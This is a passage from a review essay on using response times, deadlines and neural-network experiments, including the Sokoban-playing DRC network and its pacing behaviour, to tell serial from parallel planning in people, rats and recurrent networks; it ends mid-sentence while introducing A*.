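with each S taken at the same t. In the serial row of the table, at 225 milliseconds the person has responded only if both items were bright, so the contrast is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. At 275 milliseconds, the person is still working only if both were dim, so it is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1. A serial process that has to finish both items therefore produces a curve that dips below zero and then rises above it by an equal area. For the independent parallel process, the curve is negative between 100 and 150 milliseconds and never becomes positive.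 Real response times vary, which smooths the curves but preserves the difference. A serial result therefore has a distinctive shape, instead of being merely the absence of an interaction.

Psychologists have since applied both contrasts to memory scanning. Five people memorized two made-up words and judged whether a third word matched either. The experimenters slowed individual comparisons by making a memorized word sound like the test word. When there was no match, one person's times fitted serial processing and another's fitted parallel processing. The other three appeared to switch from serial to parallel when the gap before the test word grew from 0.7 to 2 seconds. Averaging over the five would have hidden these differences and made the group look serial.

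### Adding a second target

The *redundant-target* test compares response times for displays that contain one target with those for displays that contain two. The person responds as soon as they find any target. If a parallel process handles the two targets independently, whichever is processed first triggers the response, so people should respond faster to two targets than to one. A serial process can stop after the first target, so the second shouldn't speed it up. The experiments that Townsend reviewed mostly favoured parallel processing.

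White, Palmer and colleagues, in *Negative effects of redundant targets*, showed that mistakes change the serial prediction. If a serial reader misjudges the first target, the second provides another chance to answer correctly, but the answer comes late. Let p be the probability of judging a target correctly, and D the average time spent on a target that the reader misjudges. The reader gets the first target right with probability p, or the first wrong and the second right with probability (1 − p)p. Among correct responses, the share that needed a second look is

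(1 − p)p ÷ [p + (1 − p)p] = (1 − p)/(2 − p)

Each of these responses takes an extra D, so two targets slow the average correct response by D × (1 − p)/(2 − p). With 95% accuracy and a D of 400 milliseconds, that is 19 milliseconds. Even when White and colleagues allow for mistakes, the independent parallel model still predicts a speed-up.

In four experiments, 326 people saw one or two words flashed near the centre of a screen. Depending on the task, a target was a word in coloured letters, a real rather than invented word, or a word for a living thing. When both words were targets, they were always different words.

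A second target sped up the colour judgements by 23 to 31 milliseconds, which rules out the simple serial model for that task. It slowed the judgements about living things in all four experiments, by 11 to 70 milliseconds. It did not speed up judgements of whether the words were real, and slowed them by about 34 milliseconds in the last two experiments. In the fourth experiment, White and colleagues made the colours so faint that the colour task became the hardest of the three. A second target still sped it up, so difficulty alone does not explain the difference between colour and meaning.

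The slowing rules out the independent parallel model for word meaning, but it doesn't establish that people read the words one at a time. White and colleagues tried two parallel models that divide a fixed capacity between the words. In the first, evidence for each word builds up noisily, so the two finishing times vary a lot and the race between the words shortens response times enough that the model predicted a speed-up. In the second, the finishing times vary less, so the model can predict a slowing, because dividing the capacity can slow responses more than the race speeds them up.

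White and colleagues compared only the direction of the effects with their models, and the sizes are harder to reconcile with simple serial reading. In the third experiment, people missed only about 2% of single words for living things, yet a second target slowed them by 70 milliseconds. By the formula above, a reader would have to spend more than three seconds on a misjudged word, but the average correct response took only 0.64 seconds, so something else must have contributed. This was the first experiment to pair targets with non-targets, which may have encouraged people to check both words before answering. If a word takes about 440 milliseconds to judge, checking both on one trial in six would slow a serial reader enough to explain the result. Interference between two words read in parallel might also explain the slowing.

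Results from other experiments on words are mixed. White and colleagues describe some in which people saw two words for just long enough to read one, and seemed to recognize only one and guess the other. This fits serial reading. But people judge a word faster when the words beside it belong to the same category, even if the whole display lasts only 50 milliseconds, which suggests they take in some of the meaning of several words at once.

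Faster responses to two targets than to one do not prove parallel processing either. Garrett, Little and colleagues, in *Systems and Architectures*, found that a location where a signal could appear affects response times even when it is empty. If people check locations one at a time, including empty ones, they will sometimes check an empty location before finding a lone target. With two targets, there is no empty location to check, so responses would be faster even without parallel processing.

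A very large speed-up raises the question of what kind of parallel process produced it. If two independent targets race, the proportion of responses made by any given time cannot exceed the sum of the proportions for each target alone. For example, if people respond to each target alone within 300 milliseconds on 30% of trials, a race allows them to respond that quickly on at most 60% of trials with both. Researchers have often assumed that if people beat this limit, the brain must pool evidence from both targets before deciding. Townsend, Liu and colleagues reject that inference in *No Virginia, Violation of Miller’s Race Inequality does not Imply Coactivation*, because even parallel systems with extremely limited capacity can beat the limit.

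### A fork in a maze

To run a factorial test on a rat, an experimenter would have to slow its consideration of the left arm and the right arm separately. The experimenter could use two tones, each signaling the wait for food in one arm, and add noise to either tone. Playing both tones before the rat reaches the fork would help keep its head turns from determining which arm it gets information about first.

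Selective influence would be hard to establish. The experimenter would need to show that noise in the left tone changes only how long the rat takes to evaluate the left arm, perhaps by recording brain activity that represents each arm. But a noisy tone may make an arm less attractive as well as slower to evaluate, and the rat might take the arm with the clear tone without considering the other. If the rat's brain adds all the evidence to a single running total, as in the drift-diffusion model, it has no separate process for each arm that the experimenter could slow.

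The experimenter would also have to analyse every lap, not just those with vicarious trial and error (VTE). Using only laps where the rat hesitated would remove the fast responses from the distributions that the test compares. There should be enough laps, since the seven rats that Hasz and Redish studied ran about 3,800 each. That would give about 950 for each of the four combinations, compared with 300 to 400 trials per combination in the memory-scanning experiment.

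A redundant-target test would compare rats' choice times at forks where only one arm is worth entering with their times at forks where both are. The one-target condition is hard to design. If the other arm offers a very long wait, a rat that considers the arms one at a time will sometimes consider that arm first and lose time, so both serial and parallel accounts predict faster choices when both arms are good. If the experimenter closes the other arm, the rat has nothing to choose between and may run straight through.

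### Candidates inside a network

A neural network is easier to manipulate than a rat, but its latency may be harder to define. Many networks run for a fixed number of computing steps before each move, so they take no longer on hard problems than on easy ones. An experimenter can instead force an answer after each step and record the first step at which the answer is correct. The network may also need the same number of steps every time it sees the same puzzle. The survivor contrast would then have to use variation across matched puzzles.

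Selective influence is easier to check in a network because the experimenter can lengthen one route in a puzzle, or edit the internal activity that represents it, and then measure whether the processing of the other routes changes. This could reveal shared capacity that makes a parallel process look serial in a factorial test.

Townsend describes tests based on accuracy that might suit networks better. In one, people see five items together for 200 milliseconds, or see each of the five alone for 200 milliseconds. A serial process has only about 40 milliseconds for each item when they appear together, so it should make more mistakes, whereas a parallel process with enough capacity should do equally well in both conditions. An experimenter could give a network two small puzzles at once for ten steps, then each one alone for ten steps. Equal accuracy in both conditions would be good evidence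 of parallel processing. If the network did worse when given both puzzles at once, it might be handling them serially or dividing a limited capacity between them.

Interrupting the network can provide more direct evidence. Townsend notes that a serial process should leave at most one item partly finished when it stops, while a parallel process can leave several. If the network's internal state after a few steps contains unfinished versions of several rival routes, the network is probably developing them in parallel, as a wavefront computation would. The routes have to be rivals because, in Sokoban, partial routes for four different boxes could all belong to a single plan. Finding those together would show only that the network works on several parts of its plan at once.

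## Response times and the depth of a problem

A planning problem can offer more options at each step (a higher branching factor) or require more steps (greater depth), whereas a list of digits can only get longer. Search algorithms differ in which kind of growth slows them down. Response times can therefore help distinguish between some planning algorithms, as long as researchers vary branching factor and depth independently.

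### Five ways to solve the same tree

A person might face a decision tree with a reward at the end of every route and have to choose the first step of the best route.

An *exhaustive serial search* examines every position in the tree, one after another. With b options at each of d steps, the number of positions is

b + b² + ... + b^d = b(b^d − 1)/(b − 1)

A tree with three options at each of four steps has 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 120 positions. A tree with two options at each of six steps has 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 + 64 = 126. If each position takes 50 milliseconds, searching the first tree takes 6.0 seconds and searching the second takes 6.3, a difference most experiments would miss.

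*Wavefront computation* uses a separate processing unit for each position, and all the units work at once. In every cycle, each unit takes on the highest value among the positions one step further along, so the rewards travel back from the ends of the tree along every route at one step per cycle. They reach the first fork after four cycles in the three-option tree and six in the two-option tree, so a wavefront takes 50% longer on the two-option tree, although the trees are almost the same size. In a maze with a single goal, the wave can instead spread outwards from the goal until it reaches the start, and the number of cycles equals the length of the shortest route.

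*Sampled rollouts* follow one imagined route at a time to its end, choosing each turn at least partly at random. Ten rollouts take 40 imagined steps in the three-option tree and 60 in the two-option tree, the same 50% increase as for the wavefront. But rollouts can miss the best route, which a wavefront always finds. If the turns are completely random, ten rollouts include the best of the 81 routes in the three-option tree only 12% of the time.

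A *pruned search* drops branches that look poor. The simplest form examines the options at one step, keeps only the best and continues from there. It examines b × d positions, or 12 for either tree, but misses the best route if that route starts badly. A *cached response* takes one retrieval, whatever the size of the tree.

Adding a smaller and a larger tree makes the differences clearer:

| Algorithm | 2 options, 4 steps | 3 options, 4 steps | 2 options, 6 steps | 3 options, 6 steps |
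|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive serial search (positions) | 30 | 120 | 126 | 1,092 |
| Pruned search keeping one branch (positions) | 8 | 12 | 12 | 18 |
| Ten rollouts (imagined steps) | 40 | 40 | 60 | 60 |
| Wavefront (cycles) | 4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Cached response (retrievals) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Nobody knows beforehand how long a person spends on one position or one cycle, so only the pattern along each row is informative. Every algorithm except the cached response takes longer on the largest tree than on the smallest, so slower answers on the largest tree would rule out only the cached response. Adding a third option to the four-step tree is more revealing because it quadruples the time for an exhaustive search and increases the time for a pruned search by half, but doesn't slow the wavefront or the rollouts.

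Even a full set of four response times would not show which kind of search a person used. A wavefront with limited capacity could produce the same pattern of times as an exhaustive serial search, and a person might do more rollouts on bigger trees. As with lists of digits, response times that stayed flat as options were added would be more informative than times that rose, as long as accuracy remained high.

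### How long people plan

Several experiments have found that people take longer over deeper problems, as every row of the table except the last predicts. A standard test is the Tower of London, a puzzle that the neuropsychologist Tim Shallice introduced in 1982. A person moves three coloured balls between three pegs, which can hold up to three, two and one balls, to match a target arrangement in as few moves as possible. People generally think for longer before their first move when the solution needs more moves. But the puzzle has only 36 arrangements, and each allows two to four moves, so researchers can vary the branching factor only slightly. A search that skipped arrangements it had already examined would examine at most 36, however long the solution.

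In a brain-scanning experiment with 220 mazes, 29 people had 3.25 seconds to find the shortest route in a picture of each one. Shallow mazes had one junction and two routes to the goal, while deep mazes had two junctions and four routes. A highlight then marked one junction, and people had 1.5 seconds to indicate which way to go from there. They took 545 milliseconds on average for deep mazes and 440 for shallow ones, and were about equally accurate.

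People were supposed to have finished planning before the clock started, so the extra 105 milliseconds does not measure the time it takes to search one junction further. They took 671 milliseconds when asked about the second junction of a deep maze, so much of the slowing may come from recalling the later part of a plan, or from recognizing that junction in the ground-level view that appeared with the question. The deep mazes had more routes as well as more junctions, so the experiment could not separate the effects of the two.

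Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar (2024), in *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior*, measured planning time more directly. They had 94 people move around a four-by-four grid with walls and a hidden goal, both of which changed every 20 seconds. Once people found the goal, they had to return to it repeatedly from random starting points. In separate rounds, the screen showed the best route, so people did not need to plan. Jensen and colleagues used response times from those rounds to estimate how much of each response time in the ordinary rounds was spent thinking.

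People thought longer when they were further from the goal, and longer before the first move of a trip than before later moves. Distance correlated with thinking time at 0.27 and accounted for about 7% of the variation. The increase with distance fits either a serial search along the route or a wavefront spreading from the goal.

*Approximate planning in spatial search* tested whether people who plan more carefully also take longer. It fitted a model to each person's choices in a maze to estimate how precisely that person planned. The more precise planners took longer over their first decision and less time over later ones, which is consistent with doing most of their planning at the start. However, the regression implies that precision explains only about 1% of the variation in first decision times, and even less in later ones.

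### Searching deeper in less time

Board games allow much deeper planning than these mazes. In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023) studied four-in-a-row. Two players take turns placing pieces on a 4-by-9 board, and the first to line up four wins. The game has about 1.2 × 10^16 unfinished positions, so nobody can search it exhaustively.

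Their model of a player gives each position a rough score based on the patterns of pieces it contains. It then runs a *best-first search*, which repeatedly extends the line of play that currently looks best for both sides, and prunes low-scoring moves. Some branches therefore go much deeper than others. The model also overlooks some patterns at random, as a distracted player might.

Van Opheusden and colleagues fitted the model to the moves of 40 people without using their response times. They then added a rule that stops the search when searching further is unlikely to change the move, and used the resulting search trees to predict how long each person took. The predictions correlated with the real times at 0.35 on average, so they explained about 12% of the variation. In a separate experiment, the squares that the model considered also correlated at 0.54 with the squares that ten players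 looked at.

This is better evidence of search than response times that simply rise with difficulty, because the model's predictions came from people's choices rather than their response times. It isn't conclusive, because the model probably searches longest when several moves look about equally good, and people who were only accumulating evidence for each move would also slow down in those positions.

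The pruning in the model builds on work by Huys and colleagues, who found that people planning a series of gains and losses stop exploring a branch when they reach a large loss, even if the best sequence lies beyond it. Two trees of the same shape can therefore take different amounts of time to search. In the tree with two options at each of six steps, each first option accounts for half of the 126 positions. If one of them brings a large loss, a person who drops it at that point will examine only 64 positions. That person should answer faster than on a tree without the loss but choose wrongly whenever the best route begins with the dropped option, and few rival explanations predict both effects.

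With practice, people can even search deeper in less time. In another experiment, 30 people played four-in-a-row over five sessions. According to the model, they looked about a quarter of a move further ahead with each session and overlooked fewer patterns. They also played faster, so anyone judging depth by thinking time would have concluded that they were searching less. Van Opheusden and colleagues suggest that experienced players recognize the important patterns more quickly, so they can evaluate more positions in the same time.

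*Optimizing the depth and the direction of prospective planning using information values* gives a different reason why practice should speed people up. In its model, cached values become more accurate with experience, so looking ahead helps less and the agent searches less deeply, which takes less time. Both accounts predict faster responses, so only a practised player's choices can show whether they are searching faster or searching less.

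### When more thinking is worth the time

If people stop thinking once it no longer helps, their response times will reflect how useful further thought seems, not how large the tree is. Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues (2025), in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, tested this in about 12.5 million games. They used the chess program Stockfish to find the move that looks best after a search one turn deep, and the move that looks best after a search 15 turns deep. Then

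benefit of computation = chance of winning after the deep-search move − chance of winning after the shallow-search move

where the deep search estimates both chances. If the shallow-search move gives a 50% chance of winning and the deep-search move gives 70%, the benefit is 0.2. If both searches select the same move, the benefit is zero, however complicated the position.

Players took longer over positions with a higher benefit in all 11 of the site's time limits. In ten-minute games, they spent about 6.7 seconds more on a move with a benefit of 0.4 than on a move with no benefit. In one-minute games, the difference was about 0.67 seconds. The relationship was closer in stronger players, but within a single player's game the correlation was mostly between 0.1 and 0.2, so most of the variation in timing had other causes.

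A player can't know exactly how much a deep search would help without doing one, so Russek and colleagues also calculated an expected benefit, which is high when a deeper search could plausibly change the values of the leading moves by a lot. Players took longer over such positions even when the deep search chose the same move as the shallow one, as we would expect if they respond to uncertainty. Russek and colleagues do not specify how players judge the benefit. A player may have learned to slow down when they see an exposed king, in which case the decision to pause comes from recognition, whatever the player does during the pause.

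### Networks that decide when to think

Jensen and colleagues trained a neural network to decide when to think while navigating the same kind of maze they gave people. At each step, the network could either move one square, which took 400 milliseconds of simulated time, or do a rollout, which took 120. In a rollout, it simulated up to eight moves, drawn from its current tendencies, and predicted where they would lead. Its next input included the simulated route and a prediction of whether that route reached the goal. Each maze lasted 20 seconds, so every rollout left less time for moving. A rollout was worth doing only if it saved at least three-tenths of a move on average (120 ÷ 400).

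The researchers did not specify when the network should do rollouts. After training on 8 million episodes, it did them on about 30% of its steps. It did more of them far from the goal and early in a trip, and people also thought for longer at those points.

Jensen and colleagues made the network follow people's moves and recorded how likely it was to do a rollout at each point. The correlation between that likelihood and human thinking time was 0.19. Distance to the goal predicted thinking time better, and after they accounted for it, the network's correlation fell to 0.07. The network therefore reproduces the broad pattern of human thinking times but adds little to what distance alone predicts.

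The network reached the goal in fewer moves when the researchers forced it to do more rollouts before it set off, and it kept improving up to at least 15 rollouts. The improvement was much smaller when they allowed the extra steps but blocked the results of the rollouts, so the content of the simulations mattered, not just the extra computation. A rollout that reached the goal made the network more likely to take the first move of that route, and one that missed made it less likely. A series of these rollouts is a search, because the network generates several plans, predicts whether they succeed and adjusts its choice accordingly. However, its designers built in the ability to simulate, so the result shows that a searching system can produce human-like thinking times but doesn't establish that people produce them by searching.

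Jensen and colleagues also reanalysed recordings of *replays* in rats navigating a changing maze. Replays are rapid sequences of hippocampal firing that represent a path while the rat is stationary. The rats' next step matched the start of a replay more often if the replay had reached the goal without crossing a wall. Yet the rats did not wait longer before setting off when the goal was further away. They had to eat and then wait 5 to 15 seconds for the next reward to become available, so if the replays were planning, it could have happened during that time without delaying their departure.

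Jensen and colleagues' network can choose whether to simulate but not what to simulate. Chen, Callaway and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to select computations in recurrent neural circuits*, gave a network both choices. In a planning task, it could query any one position in a tree, for a small penalty, to find out the reward there and the connections to neighbouring positions. They compared the network with people who had 15 seconds to plan and carry out a route through such a tree and could see each reward only while looking at it.

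People and the network both concentrated on positions near the start. After examining one position, they tended to move to one that followed it or branched off beside it, and they preferred to extend routes with more reward so far. This looks more like best-first search than exhaustive search, although Chen and colleagues had required the network to examine each position before the ones beyond it.

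People and the network also returned to positions they had already examined, including those one step from the start. A searcher with perfect memory would not need to do this. Counting the positions in a tree therefore underestimates how long a forgetful searcher takes, and the error probably grows with the size of the tree because there is more to forget. But people could see the rewards only by looking at them, so some of the looking was information gathering. The order of their gaze might differ from the order in which they would simulate routes through a familiar place.

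### Brain recordings of simulated steps

Chen and colleagues also modelled an experiment in which people had to rely on memory. The participants had learned a loop of nine objects, such as a taxi, that differed in colour and category. On each trial, they could accept or reject a walk around the loop from a given object. One feature earned points and another ended the walk. If animals earned points and red objects ended the walk, they would gain two points for each animal and lose one for everything else until they came to something red. Before deciding, they had to work out what the walk was worth. A walk past two animals and two other objects would be worth 2 + 2 − 1 − 1 = 2 points.

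The experimenters recorded brain activity with magnetoencephalography, which measures the brain's magnetic fields many times a second. They compared trials that started at one object with trials that started one object earlier in the loop. If people step through the loop mentally at a steady pace, brain activity in the trials with the earlier start should match activity in the other trials after a fixed delay, because the person first has to pass one more object. This delay appeared in the people whose choices best fitted planning. The activity came from the hippocampus at first, and a week later also from the prefrontal cortex.

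This is good evidence that people can simulate steps in order, and it links time directly to depth. But the loop has no forks (a branching factor of one), so the experiment shows people following a single route to the end and judging whether it was worth taking. It doesn't show how they would handle several routes.

Chen and colleagues' network produced the same shift, with a delay of one computing step per object. It moved to the next object in the loop on 97% of its queries. This match is less surprising because the researchers withheld the rules about points and stopping from the network so that it could not memorize the answers and would have to step through the loop.

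Recordings from macaques suggest that the monkeys considered rival options in turn when choosing between two pictures whose rewards they had learned. Activity in their orbitofrontal cortex alternated between representing the value of the picture they went on to choose and the value of the other. It switched more often when the rejected picture was worth more, and on trials where the monkey chose wrongly. However, the monkeys could retrieve both values from memory, so they did not need to look ahead by predicting a sequence of events. The people on the loop did look ahead, but they had no rival routes to compare.

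### Changing the time available

A basic weakness of evidence from observed thinking times is that the person decides when to stop. Neuroscience News' *Thinking Longer Leads to Worse Decisions* describes an analysis of professional chess tournaments, in which longer thinking went with worse moves in positions of equal objective difficulty. Silicon Canals, describing what appears to be the same analysis, adds that players with more time available overall tended to make better moves.

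Longer thinking can go with worse moves even when it helps the player. Suppose that in half of all positions a chess player notices a strong move at once, plays it after 5 seconds and is right 90% of the time. In the other half no move stands out, and the player thinks for 20 seconds and is right 60% of the time. The slower moves are worse on average, even if the player would have been right only 40% of the time in those positions after 5 seconds. Comparing only positions that a chess program rates as equally difficult doesn't solve the problem, because they may not be equally difficult for that player.

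An imposed deadline gives stronger evidence than a voluntary response time because the experimenter sets the time, regardless of how the person sees the problem. If people randomly assigned to a short deadline plan less deeply, the deadline must be the cause. The forced rollouts in Jensen and colleagues' network are more informative than its voluntary ones for the same reason.

In *Adaptive integration of habits into depth-limited planning defines a habitual-goal–directed spectrum*, Keramati, Smittenaar and colleagues (2016) used deadlines to study how far ahead people plan. They proposed that people look ahead as far as they can and then use a cached value for what lies beyond, much as Daw describes. On each trial, people chose one of two pictures, then made a second choice that led to one of four final pictures. Each choice led to its usual result 70% of the time and to an unusual one otherwise.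 Only one final picture held a point, and the point moved about every five trials.

After a trial that earned a point, the depth of a person's planning determines whether they should repeat their first choice:

| Results of the two choices | Looks two steps ahead | Looks one step ahead, then uses cached values | Uses cached values only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual, usual | Repeat | Repeat | Repeat |
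| Usual, unusual | Switch | Repeat | Repeat |
| Unusual, usual | Switch | Switch | Repeat |
| Unusual, unusual | Repeat | Switch | Repeat |

In the second row, for example, the person got the point through an unusual result at the second choice. The other first choice leads to that final picture more reliably, so someone who looks two steps ahead switches to it. Someone who looks one step ahead remembers only that the second stage they reached turned out well, and repeats the choice that usually leads there. Keramati and colleagues could therefore estimate planning depth from choices alone, without assuming that slower people plan more deeply.

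Fifteen people had 2 seconds for each choice, and another 15 had 0.7 seconds. The 2-second group showed more two-step planning, whether or not the previous trial had earned a point. The 0.7-second group showed more one-step planning, but only after trials that earned a point. When Keramati and colleagues fitted mixtures of the three strategies, a blend of one-step and two-step planning best explained both groups' first choices, with more weight on one-step planning under the short deadline.

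The groups were small, and the 0.7-second group completed 500 trials while the 2-second group completed 350. The extra practice may have given the hurried group more reliable cached values, which would also favour shallower planning. Repeating the experiment with equal numbers of trials would remove that doubt.

Later experiments confirm that deadlines affect planning, but less planning does not always produce worse results. Van Opheusden and colleagues gave 30 people 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move in four-in-a-row, varying the limit at random from game to game. Estimated depth increased with the time limit, but the players did not play better. According to the model, they overlooked more patterns under the longest limit, which cancelled the benefit of the deeper search. In *How much time to figure out how to get where?*, people planned routes for about 10 seconds on average. Messages urging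 them to hurry shortened their planning but did not make their routes longer. In chess, by contrast, *Intuition and deliberation in elite expertise* reports that time pressure substantially harms even elite players' performance.

The results for routes and four-in-a-row are a problem for premise 2, because part of the time people usually take may contribute nothing to the choice, or too little for these experiments to detect.

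### Why a deadline does not identify the algorithm

A deadline can show that time matters, but it does little to distinguish the algorithms in the table, because most of them do worse with less time. A serial search leaves some routes unexamined, a sampling system runs fewer rollouts, and a wavefront stops before information from the ends has reached the first fork. Evidence accumulation also becomes less accurate when a deadline forces an early answer.

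Even the result of Keramati and colleagues' experiment is compatible with a wavefront. Suppose every position starts with a cached value, and in each cycle all positions update at once from the positions just beyond them. After one cycle, the value of each first choice combines one step of prediction with the cached values beyond it, which is one-step planning. A second cycle produces two-step planning. A shorter deadline would then allow fewer cycles and reduce the depth of planning, even if the brain never considered options one at a time.

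The pattern of mistakes could reveal more. If an interrupted system follows one route to its end before starting the next, it should have searched some routes completely and others not at all, and its mistakes should depend on the order in which it took them. An interrupted wavefront should miss everything beyond the same depth on every route. With rollouts, mistakes should be random and become rarer as the number of rollouts increases. However, a serial search that completed each level of the tree before starting the next would resemble a wavefront, so experimenters would also need to vary the number of options.

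People who know about a deadline in advance may also plan differently. *Time pressure changes how people explore and respond to uncertainty* points out that people with less time might be expected to choose less demanding strategies. Someone who knows they have only 0.7 seconds may not start a search, so the experiment would compare two different strategies instead of a complete search with an interrupted one. People can also save effort in ways other than looking less far ahead. In *Prospective Optimization with Limited Resources*, people chose a path through a moving lattice of disks, with larger disks earning more points. Their choices suggested that they traded how far ahead they planned against how often they recalculated their route. An experimenter can reduce these problems by giving everyone the same instructions and interrupting them at unpredictable moments after they have begun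 to plan.

### Other reasons why deep problems take longer

Deeper problems usually put more on the screen, which takes people longer to read whether or not they search. The trees with 120 and 126 positions help separate reading from search because they take about the same time to read, but one is 50% deeper than the other. Experimenters can also let people study the display before revealing which end holds the reward, and start timing at the reveal. They should measure the first response separately, since a six-step route requires more key presses than a four-step one.

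Depth can also change how close the options are in value. In the scanning experiment, people answered more slowly in single-junction mazes when the two routes were similar in length, even though the depth was the same. If the best routes in a deep problem are more closely matched than those in a shallow one, people will take longer for that reason alone. Researchers therefore need to match the difference in value between the best and second-best first choices across the trees they compare.

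Practice is harder to equalize. There are more deep positions than shallow ones, so people meet any particular deep position less often and are less likely to have memorized a response to it. A system that only retrieved answers, and retrieved familiar ones faster, would then be slower on deep problems. Using new problems on every trial reduces this difference in familiarity, although people may still recognize familiar patterns.

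People's reluctance to make an effort can produce the opposite error. A person who finds a problem too deep to be worth solving may guess, so latency can level off or fall as depth increases. Researchers could mistake this for parallel processing or a cached response. Accuracy helps distinguish these explanations, because people who give up should make more mistakes. Experimenters can also offer more money for correct answers on the deepest problems. If people then take longer and choose better, they had been stopping early, and their original response times measured how much thinking they were willing to do rather than how much the problem required.

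## Recurrent networks that solve more when given extra steps

People who know about a deadline may switch to an easier strategy, which makes it hard to tell what effect more time would have had. Experimenters can better control a recurrent neural network, which repeats the same calculation and keeps a memory from one round to the next. They can add rounds after training without changing the problem, then read the network's internal state after each round. Researchers have done this most thoroughly with the Sokoban network that Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019.

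### Inside the Sokoban player

In Sokoban, the player moves a box by walking into it. Boxes can't be pulled, so a box in a corner is stuck for good. The standard levels have four boxes and four targets on an eight-by-eight playing area. In the version that Taufeeque and colleagues used, the player loses 0.1 points for every step, gains 1 point for putting a box on a target, and gains 10 for finishing the level.

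The network's design is called the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC). A ConvLSTM is a layer whose memory has the same layout as the puzzle, with a set of stored numbers for each square. The version that researchers have studied most has three such layers, and it chooses each move as follows:

1. An encoder converts the picture of the level into numbers for each square.
2. The first layer updates its memory from the encoded picture, its own previous memory and the latest output of the third layer. The second and third layers then update in turn.
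3. The network repeats these three updates twice more. Each pass through the three layers is a *tick*.
4. A final block reads the third layer and gives a probability for each of the four possible moves, along with an estimate of future reward.

The network therefore performs nine layer updates before every move. In each update, a square receives information mainly from itself and its eight neighbours, so most information travels one square at a time. A shortcut also shares a summary of the whole grid. The memory carries over to the next move, so the network can continue its earlier work.

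A thinking step runs the same three ticks on the same picture, but the experimenters discard the move the network selects. Six thinking steps add 18 ticks, or 54 layer updates. The network learned from reward alone. Nobody gave it a copy of the game's rules or a search procedure, or programmed it to use the extra ticks for planning.

After a billion training steps, the DRC solved 99% of ordinary test levels, compared with 74% for a network built from fully connected LSTM layers. Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour, so they took the DRC's improvement on medium levels when given idle steps as a sign of planning. They asked whether a definition of planning should exclude a network that imitated a planner almost perfectly without looking ahead. Anyone who infers internal search from latency has to exclude such a network, because the inference is about the process that produces the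 behaviour.

The selection of medium levels may also have increased the benefit. These were levels that a smaller DRC had failed to solve in ten attempts with its memory erased before every move, so carrying work over from one step to the next probably matters more on them than usual.

### What the network does with the time

Taufeeque and colleagues trained their own DRC, which solved 76.6% of medium levels. Giving it six thinking steps at the start raised its success rate by 4.7%. Some levels it solved only with these extra steps. Without them, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early, which could make the rest of the level impossible.

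To see what changed inside the network, they trained a *probe*, a simple model that reads the network's memory and predicts which way a box will leave each square. The probe's F1 score was 86.4%. F1 combines the share of predicted pushes that happen with the share of actual pushes that the probe predicts. The probe predicted at least 90% of pushes 50 steps in advance. Editing the memory along the directions the probe had found could redirect a box in 82.5% of cases, if any alternative direction that avoided an obvious dead end counted as a success.

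During thinking steps, the plan that the probe reads becomes longer and more accurate. The extra time therefore contains processing relevant to the network's choice, as premise 2 states. This evidence is stronger than any available for a hesitating rat, because the experimenters added the time themselves, watched the plan develop, and changed the network's moves by editing the plan.

More thinking time does not always help, though. The network's success rate dropped slightly beyond 16 thinking steps. One level from another collection needed 128 steps, but the network solved a second level with up to 16 steps and failed it with 32 or more.

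### Walking in circles

The network sometimes gets extra time by walking in a loop without touching any box, although each step lowers its score. Taufeeque and colleagues call this pacing. They recorded 13,702 such cycles on medium levels, most of which began within the first five steps, when a wrong push can still make the level unsolvable.

They compared each step in a cycle with a step at the same point in another level where the network wasn't pacing. On hard levels, the plan's F1 score was 51% when a cycle began and 68% at the matched steps. The score rose by 0.96 percentage points per step during cycles, compared with 0.60 outside them, and the plan grew by 2.03 squares per step instead of 1.37.

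This shows that the network paces when its plan is poor, but it is weaker evidence that pacing causes the improvement, because a plan that starts at 51% has more room to improve than one that starts at 68%. The interventions are more convincing. Six thinking steps at the start of a level removed about 75% of the early cycles. In another test, the researchers waited until the network was about to start a cycle and gave it as many thinking steps as the cycle would have taken. In at least 60% of levels, its next 30 steps matched those it had taken after pacing. Thirty steps is the median length of a whole solution to an ordinary level, so the thinking steps had largely the same effect as pacing.

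They also trained new networks that could stand still. The less they penalized standing still, the more often the networks did it, while the total number of steps spent in cycles or standing still stayed roughly constant. Some cycles remained, so a minority of cycles may be accidents.

The network could do all this without judging that more time would be worthwhile. Training may have penalized pushes made before the plan was complete, leaving harmless moves as the default until then. A probe trained to detect whether the network was in a cycle had an F1 score of only 31%, so the network may have no clear internal record that it is pacing.

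### Pacing compared with vicarious trial and error

Pacing resembles vicarious trial and error (VTE) in some respects but not in others:

| | VTE in rats | Pacing in the DRC |
|---|---|---|
| Movement | Pauses and turns the head towards the options in turn | Walks in a loop without touching a box |
| New information | May see or smell something new | None, since the whole puzzle is always visible |
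| Timing | When rules are new, offers are close or a routine breaks | Mostly in the first five steps of a level |
| Cost | Delays food | 0.1 points per step |
| State of the plan | Uncertain, since sweeps may represent only places or a goal | Poor at the start of a cycle, then improving |
| Evidence that time helps | Mostly correlations with good choices | Success rises when experimenters add time |

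The second row matters most. A rat may be collecting information when it turns its head, but the Sokoban network already receives the whole puzzle as input, so its loops can only provide time for computation. The loops show that a system can learn to make moves that bring it no closer to its goal in order to gain that time, but not that rats do this.

An experimenter could run the substitution test by holding rats at a fork behind a transparent door for a few seconds. If VTE mainly provides time, the rats should turn their heads less once the door opens and choose just as well. But they could also look around while they waited, so the experimenter would have to hide the arms during the delay to separate time spent looking from time spent thinking.

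A rat showing VTE also turns towards its options, whereas most of the DRC's pacing has no obvious relation to them. However, in one level specially built with two equally good routes, the DRC took three steps to the right, came back and went left. This looks much more like VTE, but a single level can't show how common the behaviour is.

Training may affect both how much a network paces and how much it gains from extra steps. As training continued, the benefit of added thinking time slowly shrank on medium levels but persisted on hard ones. Taufeeque and colleagues suspect that the network was learning when to pace on medium levels. If so, a network might gain little from extra steps because it already paces enough, and an experimenter who tested only for a gain would wrongly conclude that time didn't matter.

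### A poor match with A*

If the network used its time as an ordinary search program does, the levels that are hard for the program should also take the network longest. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this with A*, a standard search algorithm. A* keeps a list of positions that it has reached but not yet explored. It repeatedly selects the one with the lowest value of

moves made so far + estimated moves remaining

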